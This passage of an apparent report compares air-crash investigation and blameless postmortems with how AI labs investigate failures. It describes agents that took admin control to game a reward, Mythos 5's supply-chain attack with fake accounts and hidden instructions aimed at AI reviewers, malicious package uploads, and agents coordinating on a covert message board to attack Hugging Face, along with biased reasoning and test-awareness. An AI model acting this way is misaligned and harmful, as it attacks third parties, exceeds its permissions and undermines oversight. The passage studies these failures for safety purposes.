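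The NTSB can answer that the probable cause is only one sentence in a long report. In the Mountain View case, it listed insufficient federal oversight among seven safety issues, and most of its recommendations concerned matters outside the probable cause. A broad analysis can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels obliged to act. Still, the probable cause is what most people read, and its wording matters. It begins with Autopilot for Mountain View, but with the driver's failure to respond for one of the Ford crashes. *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB by the research institute RAND, also recommended a fuller statement of causes. There is little evidence on whether Leveson's method prevents more accidents, which would be very hard to test.

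### Weak powers and interested helpers

The NTSB is only "an advisory body", as Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, remarked when the board and Tesla fell out over the Mountain View investigation. In 2017 the board asked the government to define what data cars should record about their automation and to apply that definition to new cars. NHTSA planned to propose a rule covering some of this, but dropped the plan in 2025. In 2026 the board closed its requests as failures and made a new one. Meanwhile, the European Union has required new car models since 2022 to record the activity of their safety systems.

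There is a good reason the NTSB can recommend rules but not write them. If it wrote them, it would have to investigate its own rules after the next crash. It would also have to weigh costs and negotiate with industry before recommending anything, and companies would have more reason to send lawyers instead of engineers to its investigations. But because the board can't require anyone to follow its recommendations, a sound one can go unused for nine years, and people may die in the meantime.

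The dispute was about the party system. Tesla had joined the investigation and signed an agreement not to release information about it, but then published a statement about the crash. The NTSB (2018) called the statement incomplete and speculative in a letter removing Tesla from the investigation. Fortune (2018) reported Tesla's claim that it had withdrawn so that it could speak freely.

Manufacturers that take part in an investigation have their own interests to protect, and RAND warned that these conflicts of interest could damage the NTSB's integrity, or at least appear to. But the board can't easily do without their help. It has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, according to the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*. In the Ford cases, it could not have established that BlueCruise was on without data that Ford helped to retrieve.

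Keeping the parties out of the analysis helps, but a company could still mislead investigators about the facts. The best defence is probably to test the product independently. In one of the Ford cases, investigators had a driver in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, and the car's system recorded that he was looking at the road.

### Macrae's case for AI "tin kickers"

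Carl Macrae, who studies safety at Nottingham University Business School, wants investigators of this kind for AI. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasts "tin kickers", slang for air crash investigators, with the hunters in the film *Blade Runner*, who track down rogue androids and destroy them. The hunters work in secret to find one deviant individual and punish it for breaking a standard. Tin kickers study the whole system, and their only aim is to learn. They try to understand why odd behaviour made sense at the time, and they involve everyone affected while keeping control of the findings.

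The Blade Runner approach to the July incident would be to delete the research model that led the intrusion. That might be sensible, but the shared software store would remain, and the next model could exploit it. Macrae's approach would cover the store, the training and the decision to restart the tests.

Macrae's main evidence is aviation's safety record, which also owes a lot to better engines, training and enforceable regulation. His examples show how hard it is to transfer the approach to other industries. Tesla had not acknowledged the recommendations made after the 2016 crash, while Uber promised a proper safety management system within five years of the Tempe crash. Macrae takes these cases as reasons to hurry. They could equally suggest that a board needs a regulator willing to back it, as the Mountain View crash also does.

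### Which of aviation's conditions does AI meet?

AI labs can record more than an aircraft does, including an agent's chain of thought, but someone has to keep the data and look at it. Since NHTSA began requiring crash reports for Level 2 cars in 2021, Tesla has filed about 85% of them. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically, while Ford learned of one of its fatal crashes from an online forum. An AI company whose customers run agents on their own computers could also have to learn of failures from outside sources.

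A board could also track the companies that build the most capable models, because there are only a few, as with makers of large airliners. It would find it much harder to track the businesses that use those models, or anyone who downloads one and modifies it.

AI companies have some shared interest in avoiding accidents. After OpenAI's July incident, the Federal Trade Commission sent demands to Anthropic as well. But the incentive is weaker than in aviation, because a crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, while the victim in July was another company.

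The largest difference may be speed. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report published two years after a crash still applies to thousands of flights. The Mountain View investigation took 23 months, and in that time an AI lab may replace its best model several times. An AI board would have to issue some recommendations early, as the NTSB did about California's barriers. It should also focus on what outlasts any one model, such as how labs isolate their tests and who can stop a test. Driver inattention is a similarly lasting problem, since drivers were still looking away from the road in 2024 regardless of changes to the software.

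AI mostly lacks common standards. Aircraft designs need official approval, and aircraft must carry recorders that store specified data. AI agents have no equivalent requirements, so two labs might describe the same behaviour in ways that nobody could compare. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that favours an independent AI investigation agency, warns that such inconsistent data may be useless for statistics.

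Boards also built up their knowledge over many similar accidents. Britain established its air accident investigators in 1915. Investigators can still explain failures in new technology. They found out why the Comet airliner broke up in the 1950s, and the NTSB identified the weakness in Tesla's driver monitoring after the first fatal Autopilot crash. But in the Tesla case, the NTSB could draw on decades of research showing that people are bad at supervising machines. Nobody has comparable research on hundreds of AI agents cooperating without permission.

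Whitby thinks AI companies could learn to share information about their failures as airlines and aircraft makers do, since those companies also compete and still accept that investigators will publish their failures. The NTSB publishes its findings whether or not the company likes them, so this openness depends little on generosity. It can also disclose trade secrets to protect public safety, after giving the company a chance to comment. An AI board with similar powers would not need competitors to volunteer much. But it would have to withhold some details that an air crash investigator could usually publish, because a full account of how AI agents broke into a company could help someone else do the same.

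## Blameless reviews in software companies and AI labs

A safety board takes a year or two to investigate a crash, but when a website goes down, engineers usually restore it within hours and write up what happened within days or weeks. At many software companies this write-up is a *blameless postmortem*, in which engineers look for conditions that should change and the company punishes nobody for an honest mistake. AI labs, which also run large online services, have adopted the practice.

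### From just culture to the postmortem

Blameless reviews come from industries where mistakes can kill people. In 1997 the psychologist James Reason described a *just culture*, in which people trust their organisation enough to report mistakes but also know what behaviour it won't accept. GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide for airlines and air traffic control, builds on this definition. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture* (2007) made the term better known. Reason wanted organisations to agree on the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Dekker thought it mattered more who draws that line, since a prosecutor and a pilot's colleagues will probably put it in different places.

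John Allspaw, a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy and later its chief technology officer, brought these ideas to software in a 2012 blog post. The post describes a vicious circle that starts when managers punish, shame or retrain an engineer who contributed to a failure. Engineers then trust managers less and keep quiet about what they did and saw. As a result, managers know less about how engineers really do their work, and more failures follow.

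According to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, the company held its reviews after events with surprising outcomes, and staff built the timeline together. Engineers could describe what they had done and what they had expected without fear of punishment. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes how some emailed the whole company about their own mistakes so that nobody would repeat them.

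Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, cites Allspaw and helped spread the practice. In the handbook's invented example, reproduced in a talk at the engineering conference Conf42 (2022), a search service for Shakespeare's works collapses for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet, losing an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The review summarises the damage and gives the causes as very heavy traffic and a fault that used up resources whenever a search failed. It includes a timeline and a list of actions, each with an owner and a tracking number so that colleagues can check whether it has been done. A section on where the team got lucky is a good place to record near misses.

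### What made sense at the time

Dekker's principle of *local rationality* is that people do what makes sense to them, given what they know, what they want and what they are paying attention to. If an investigator finds an action baffling, they have probably missed something. Asking someone "Why did you ignore the alert?" invites an excuse, whereas asking what else was on the screen that night might reveal that the alert looked exactly like forty harmless ones, a problem the company can fix.

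Google's version goes further than Dekker's principle by assuming that everyone "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had", a line from its handbook quoted in Bring the Donuts' *Blameless Post Mortems*. This charitable assumption isn't always true, because people can have understandable reasons for doing the wrong thing. Dekker's principle only requires the investigator to find the reasons for a decision, so it still works when the decision was bad.

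Reason used a *substitution test* to help decide the separate question of whether somebody deserves blame. Reviewers ask whether a well-motivated, equally competent and similarly qualified colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the reviewers check for gaps in training, selection or experience, and consider negligence only if they find none. In the foreword to the 2004 guide, Reason wrote that aviation organisations that had started distinguishing blameless from culpable actions judged only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

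The test is too harsh when the reviewers know how things ended, for the reasons Fischhoff found. It can also be too lenient, because a whole group may share a bad habit. NASA's managers would probably have passed it before the Challenger launch, because most of them had come to accept damaged seals. A fairer version for OpenAI's on-call staff would involve giving the June 27 alert to several equally qualified responders who did not know which incident it came from.

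### Does protection from blame bring out more reports?

The best-known evidence comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of eight hospital units. Edmondson expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors, but she found higher rates of detected errors where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly. The investigators who counted the errors used both patients' records and reports from staff, so the rate depended on how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by openness, and this ranking nearly matched their ranking by detected error rate.

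In one of the stricter units, a nurse who had made a mistake reported being "made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Edmondson told the magazine that the effect occurred at the level of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and varied within the same hospital. A company therefore can't become blameless just by announcing a policy. However, the study covered only eight units, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The more open units might also have had sicker patients and more chances to make errors.

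In 1997, a Danish freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). Parliament changed the law in 2001 to protect people who report incidents. Pilots and controllers now have immunity if they report an event within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching their confidentiality is an offence (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024).

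Reports of operational problems in flight then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. But the same law also made reporting mandatory, which probably explains some of the increase.

Other cases separate the two better. Dutch prosecutors brought a case against three controllers over a 1998 incident in which a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was on the runway. The court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reported that controllers' incident reports still fell by 50%. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a programme for American controllers that generated far more reports than they had historically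 filed. Obligation can't explain that increase, because the programme was voluntary.

The evidence that protection from blame raises reporting is reasonably good. In several countries, reporting rose when reporters were protected and fell when they were exposed, and Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern across reporting systems generally. However, none of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and much of it comes from agencies that wanted the protections.

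It is much harder to show that more reports mean fewer accidents. If a hospital unit makes 100 errors a month and reports 10% of them, it files 10 reports. If a new manager then halves the errors and raises the reporting rate to 60%, the unit files 30 reports, three times as many as before.

The Danish controllers' figures show how large this effect can be. Total reports rose 65-fold, but reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the number of these events was about the same in both years, controllers had previously reported roughly a third of them, and hardly any of the less serious events.

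Reports are more useful for finding a problem than for measuring safety. Recorded runway incursions by Danish private pilots, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it shouldn't be, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The regulator had run a campaign on the subject in late 2002, which may have prompted more reports at first. The later fall could be real, since the total number of reports stayed at around 3,700 a year on average. The regulator learned that most of the problem came from one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and it could act on that without knowing the true rate.

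Safety can also improve without better reporting. A study reported by FlightGlobal found that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Google says blameless reviews make its systems more reliable, but it bases this on its own experience, not a comparison with teams that do things differently.

### Consequences, promises and names

One worry is that "blameless" will come to mean that nobody ever faces consequences. Reason shared this worry, and thought the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s had failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. A just culture is meant to solve this by having people agree beforehand on what behaviour is unacceptable. In Denmark, controllers can still be required to retrain or give up their certificate, as long as the purpose is to restore competence and not to punish. Yet in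 Allspaw's vicious circle, retraining is one of the things that make engineers go quiet. Controllers may find it harder than their employers do to tell help from punishment.

A second problem is that action items go undone. Just after an outage everyone wants to prevent the next one, but a month later the engineers have new features to finish. Inside a company, it helps to give each item an owner and a tracking number. When a company publishes its postmortem, outsiders usually see the promises but not the tracking system, and nobody grades the results as the NTSB does. Outsiders can compare the promises with visible behaviour, as Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) set out to do, but many promises concern internal tests.

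Blameless reviews also tend to leave out who made the decision. This protects engineers from their managers, but once a review is published, it also protects the managers from outside criticism. Defenders are right that the lesson is usually clear without names, but readers do need to know people's roles. If a review records that the head of product overruled the testers, the company can see that it may need to change who has the last word, which it couldn't learn from "We decided to launch."

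Finally, the method assumes good faith, but a company can't fully protect the people who show it. It can promise not to discipline engineers for speaking openly, but not that a court will never see the document. Engineers who expect a lawsuit may therefore be careful about what they write, even if they trust their manager. Danish air traffic controllers, by contrast, have a law to protect them.

### Four reviews by AI labs

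After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later and published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation.

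The other two reviews come from Anthropic. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* explains why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers several weeks in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became forgetful and less capable.

| Review | Stated cause | Evidence shown | Changes made or promised | Left out |
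|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Several training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check | An account of the tests and the launch decision, without figures | Behaviour problems can block a launch; new tests for flattery; more weight for testers' impressions | Who decided, how many testers had doubts, how much harm users suffered |
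| xAI, July 2025 | Outdated code made Grok imitate posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours | The instructions that xAI blamed | Removed the code and reworked the system | Who made the change, and why nobody caught it before release |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | A routing error, a misconfigured server and a compiler bug | Dates, technical detail, and the share of requests that the routing error affected, up to 16% for one model | More sensitive tests, running continuously on live systems; better debugging tools | The share of requests that the other two bugs affected |
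| Anthropic, April 2026 | A lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less | Dates, the exact instruction, and a 3% drop on one test | Broader tests of every change to instructions; gradual releases; more staff on the public version | How many users had problems, and how the company first answered their complaints |

OpenAI gave the best account of the warnings it had before launch. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while but had no launch test for it. It relied on the test results and user feedback and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but compared its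 later one to a good outage postmortem.

Even so, as with the security alerts of June 2026, outsiders can't judge the decision without knowing how often similar doubts had proved unfounded. Letting testers' doubts block a launch is still a sensible remedy if a delay does little harm, but OpenAI did not estimate how many good updates this would delay.

Customers noticed both failures before Anthropic's tests detected them. In 2025, the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong, as Willison noted. Complaints jumped on August 29 after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two. In 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but struggled to tell them apart from the usual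 variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug harder for engineers to find.

Anthropic's tests fell short again seven months after it had promised more sensitive ones. The company could have done everything it promised and still missed the 2026 problems, because they came from changes to the product built on top of the models, while the 2025 bugs were in the systems that run the models. But the second review doesn't report what became of the earlier actions. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) had complained that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and was simply relying more on evaluations of the model. Unit tests alone would not have been enough in 2026, because the memory bug got past them as well as several human and automated code reviews.

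None of the four reviews properly examined whether the failure was predictable, though Anthropic ran one useful experiment. It gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the surrounding code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the memory bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, so a customer with the same code would probably have missed it at the time. Like OpenAI's claim about its monitor, the result would be more convincing with a false-alarm rate.

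OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that they had made bad choices, without naming anyone. Anthropic also reset its subscribers' usage limits as modest redress. xAI blamed outdated code and stressed that the fault was separate from Grok's underlying language model. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an old instruction had made the bot mirror the tone and context of other people's posts. But the model contributed too, because it praised Hitler when told to match the tone of a conversation.

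Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also made a more deliberate change, updating Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Both changes may have contributed. If the old code caused most of the damage, the lesson is about checking software before release, but if the new instruction did, it is about who approves such instructions, because somebody at xAI chose to add it.

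Other companies can learn from these reviews too. Any lab that rewards its models for pleasing users could end up with models that flatter them, as OpenAI did. Anthropic's findings are even easier to apply. It found that a short instruction to write less could make an agent worse at coding, and that staff need to use exactly the version that customers have.

### Quick answers that nobody can check

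Companies can review themselves quickly. OpenAI published its explanation a week after the update, xAI took about four days, and Anthropic's 2026 review came three days after the last fix. These companies had the logs and could easily talk to the people who wrote the code, which probably makes a company the best investigator of its own narrow technical faults.

That advantage is smaller when the question is why the company made a choice. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make the agent faster and help customers stay within their usage limits, knowing that this would also make it slightly less intelligent. It told users about the change at the time. Anthropic insists that it never intentionally degrades its models, but whether this change counts as degrading one depends on whether a setting is part of the model. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude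 Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many customers suspected the company was short of computing power. Anthropic attributed the problems to the technical causes in its review, and outsiders cannot see how much any shortage influenced the decision.

They can't easily check the size of the problem either. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, while Anthropic's review gives a figure for only one of its three changes, a 3% drop. The two figures measure different things, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to reconcile them.

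Commercial pressure also affects what companies explain and when. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reported that Anthropic took seven weeks to give a full explanation, which came on the day OpenAI released a competing model. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

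This is a reason to trust some parts of the reviews more than others, though it doesn't make them dishonest. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had overridden its testers, so the admission is probably true. xAI's claim that its language model was not at fault was convenient for the company, so it deserves more doubt. The same caution applies to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident.

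A company can miss incidents even when it wants to find them all. After the July incident, Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which its models had gained internet access during cybersecurity tests and affected others. It missed one from January 2026, and found it in August only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

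## Finding the cause when the failure is new

Most outages at a software company resemble earlier ones, so its engineers have a rough idea of which causes are common. Investigators of a new kind of failure have a single event, several explanations that fit it, and no earlier cases to help them choose.

Bayes' rule shows why the event alone often can't settle the matter. For two explanations A and B and some evidence E,

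P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The last ratio measures how much better A predicts the evidence than B does. If both explanations predict the crash equally well, the ratio is 1, and the crash doesn't help an investigator choose between them. Records of past cases could supply the starting odds, P(A) / P(B), but a new failure has no such records, so the investigator has to guess. The investigator needs evidence that one explanation predicts better than the other, and may have to run an experiment to get it.

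In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz studied how organisations learn when they have very few events to learn from. An organisation can learn more from a single event by recording more of its details and having people with different interests interpret it. It can also add events that nearly happened, such as near collisions between aircraft, and imagined events. Near collisions are ambiguous evidence, because they suggest both that flying is dangerous and that pilots avoid collisions. March and colleagues also distinguished reliable learning from valid learning. Learning is reliable when people come to share an account of what happened, which they can easily do even if the account predicts nothing. It is valid when the account helps them predict and control what happens next.

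### The Comet

On January 10, 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while a committee considered what might have gone wrong. Much of the wreckage was still on the seabed, and the committee thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made dozens of changes to the aircraft, and flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

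Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment then took a Comet that had already made 1,221 flights and put its fuselage in a tank of water. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. After the equivalent of another 1,836 flights, the cabin split, starting at the corner of an opening in its side. Repeated pressurisation had slowly cracked the metal, a process engineers call fatigue. Either fire or fatigue could have left a Comet in pieces on the seabed, but only fatigue would also make a cabin split in a tank with no engines running.

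De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its test cabin had survived more than 10,000 simulated flights. But the company had earlier tested the same cabin's strength at twice the normal pressure. This had stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet in service. So a test can closely match real conditions and still mislead because of one difference that nobody thought important.

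AI investigators can repeat an event more easily than aircraft investigators can, because they can run a model hundreds of times from the same starting point. An AI lab can often run the kinds of histories that March and colleagues had to imagine.

### Searching old records

A failure that looks unprecedented may have happened before on a smaller scale. After the July incident, OpenAI used its models' chains of thought to review millions of old runs. It found that in one training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch.

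One agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular "updated" time. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored and found that its browser had administrator rights, then used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received a reward for this.

Unauthorised data sharing rose sharply during the training run, but the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant. The agents seem to have learned to make more use of messaging, rather than to message each other more often.

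A trend like this can have more than one cause. An agent might probe more because training rewarded probing, or because it had become better at finding things to probe, as models get better at most things during training. OpenAI had also tuned its search using what it knew about July, and a search tuned this way is best at finding what investigators already have in mind.

Anthropic searched its own records for incidents instead of trends. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. Because the search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, it missed the set that contained the January incident.

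Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 = 24%).

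The four incidents also provide less evidence than four independent incidents would, because they all took place in tests built by the same outside partner, and in all of them the prompt incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access.

### Replaying the event

In July, Anthropic had a simple explanation for the first three incidents. The models appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake, since they regularly wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and the obvious remedy for those would be to configure the tests correctly. If this explanation is right, a model should stop once it learns that its target is real.

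The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, could check that prediction against an incident in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters off. Their task was to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

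In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into software the target might use. It submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

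Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers did not at first know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. In reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still treated the developers it found there as part of the test.

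Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack from just before the model submitted its code. A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary before letting the model continue. They made up to 16 edits at once, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Another AI model simulated the websites' responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

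After about four edits, Mythos 5 said the attack was harmful and out of scope more than half the times it was asked directly. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns, so the true rate is very likely above 86%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 reruns. They counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so these figures are higher than the rate of completed attacks. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for a fictional one.

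Anthropic got a more mixed result when it replayed one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. In the replays, hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge this but did not significantly change what it did. When Anthropic inserted one line just before the model's next action, plainly stating that the site was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

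The position of the correction may explain part of the difference. Anthropic found that a reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. The institute had put its corrections in a summary at the start of reruns that could last 50 steps. If momentum matters this much, developers should repeat an agent's limits as it works or, better, enforce them outside the model.

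In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on. In one experiment, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

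Järviniemi and colleagues found the same bias. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the date was 2026, although that was the correct date. A chain of thought is still valuable evidence, and the researchers could hardly have understood the incident without it. But investigators should treat it like testimony from a witness with an interest in the outcome, and check it against what the agent did.

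Replays can also separate incidents that look alike. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target of its test. This model wrote openly that the company was real, but assumed that it had permission. Anthropic replayed the decision with one thing changed at a time:

| What the model saw | How often it acted against the company |
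|---|---|
| The original transcript | 69% |
| Added evidence that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Better information about permission would therefore probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but might have done much less about Mythos 5.

OpenAI's best-known replay result is that its public products' instructions and software can make break-ins more than 100 times rarer. This result is harder to interpret. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it credits ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The instructions and the software also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

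OpenAI had locked away the research model that led the July attack, so METR's investigators could not run it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it denied the investigators the best evidence. A lab could keep such a model available in a fully isolated environment, only for replays.

### Other models in the same situation

If only one model misbehaves in a given situation, the cause is probably something about that model, but if most do, the situation deserves more attention. Järviniemi and colleagues gave the edited summaries to ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 reruns.

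These models had inherited an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, and some of them might never have started one on their own. So the researchers also invented 100 new cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and stated which target was in scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. Three of those four, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, had often continued the inherited attack.

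The situation therefore matters, but models differ greatly in how they respond to it. A low attack rate doesn't always mean that a model is showing restraint. When GPT-5.5 didn't carry out an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles. Consistent with this, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

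Testing a model in a simulation differs from testing a Comet's fuselage in a tank, because the model may recognise the simulation and behave differently. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily than it would outside the simulation, so 32% could be too high. It could also be too low, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models raised it far more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

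This problem will probably get worse as models improve. Investigators can partly address it by building replays from real transcripts and real software where that is safe. They can also ask models afterwards what they thought the exercise was for, and report results separately for runs in which the model showed no suspicion.

### Changing the training

Replays show what triggers a behaviour, but not where the model learned it. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour disappears. In the July case, an obvious candidate is the part of the research model's training when the improvised message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI could repeat that training with both closed.

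Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so labs have good reason not to do this often. They could use smaller models, but a small model might never show the behaviour. OpenAI's evidence about training is mainly trends within runs and examples of agents being rewarded for breaking rules. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Anthropic came closer to an experiment, though it added tasks to training instead of removing something. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Its training transcripts contained examples of such reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Anthropic then added more tasks meant to teach good conduct, which reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

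This is useful evidence for the remedy but weak evidence about the cause. A remedy can work without correcting what caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. The UK researchers suspect that training favours models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, since they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

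### OpenAI's account of July

OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a combination of four factors. Training had taught its models to cheat, persist, and work together, and the messages they exchanged then drew other agents into the same project.

The explanation with the best evidence is probably that agents persisted on tasks that may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those given more tended to join the board more often. Because OpenAI set those amounts, this is closer to an experiment than most of the other evidence.

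OpenAI gives a plausible account of how unauthorised communication between agents began. Agents in training sometimes wrote notes into shared infrastructure, as a form of memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, realised that there were other agents, and began to reply. OpenAI believes the habit came from its official messaging tool, but it has not reported testing this, for instance by training a model without the tool.

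The outside researchers provide the best evidence that agents adopted each other's goals. Wijk and colleagues identified one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. The researchers also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the board's research would be useful to everyone on it.

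### Did the agents want the answers?

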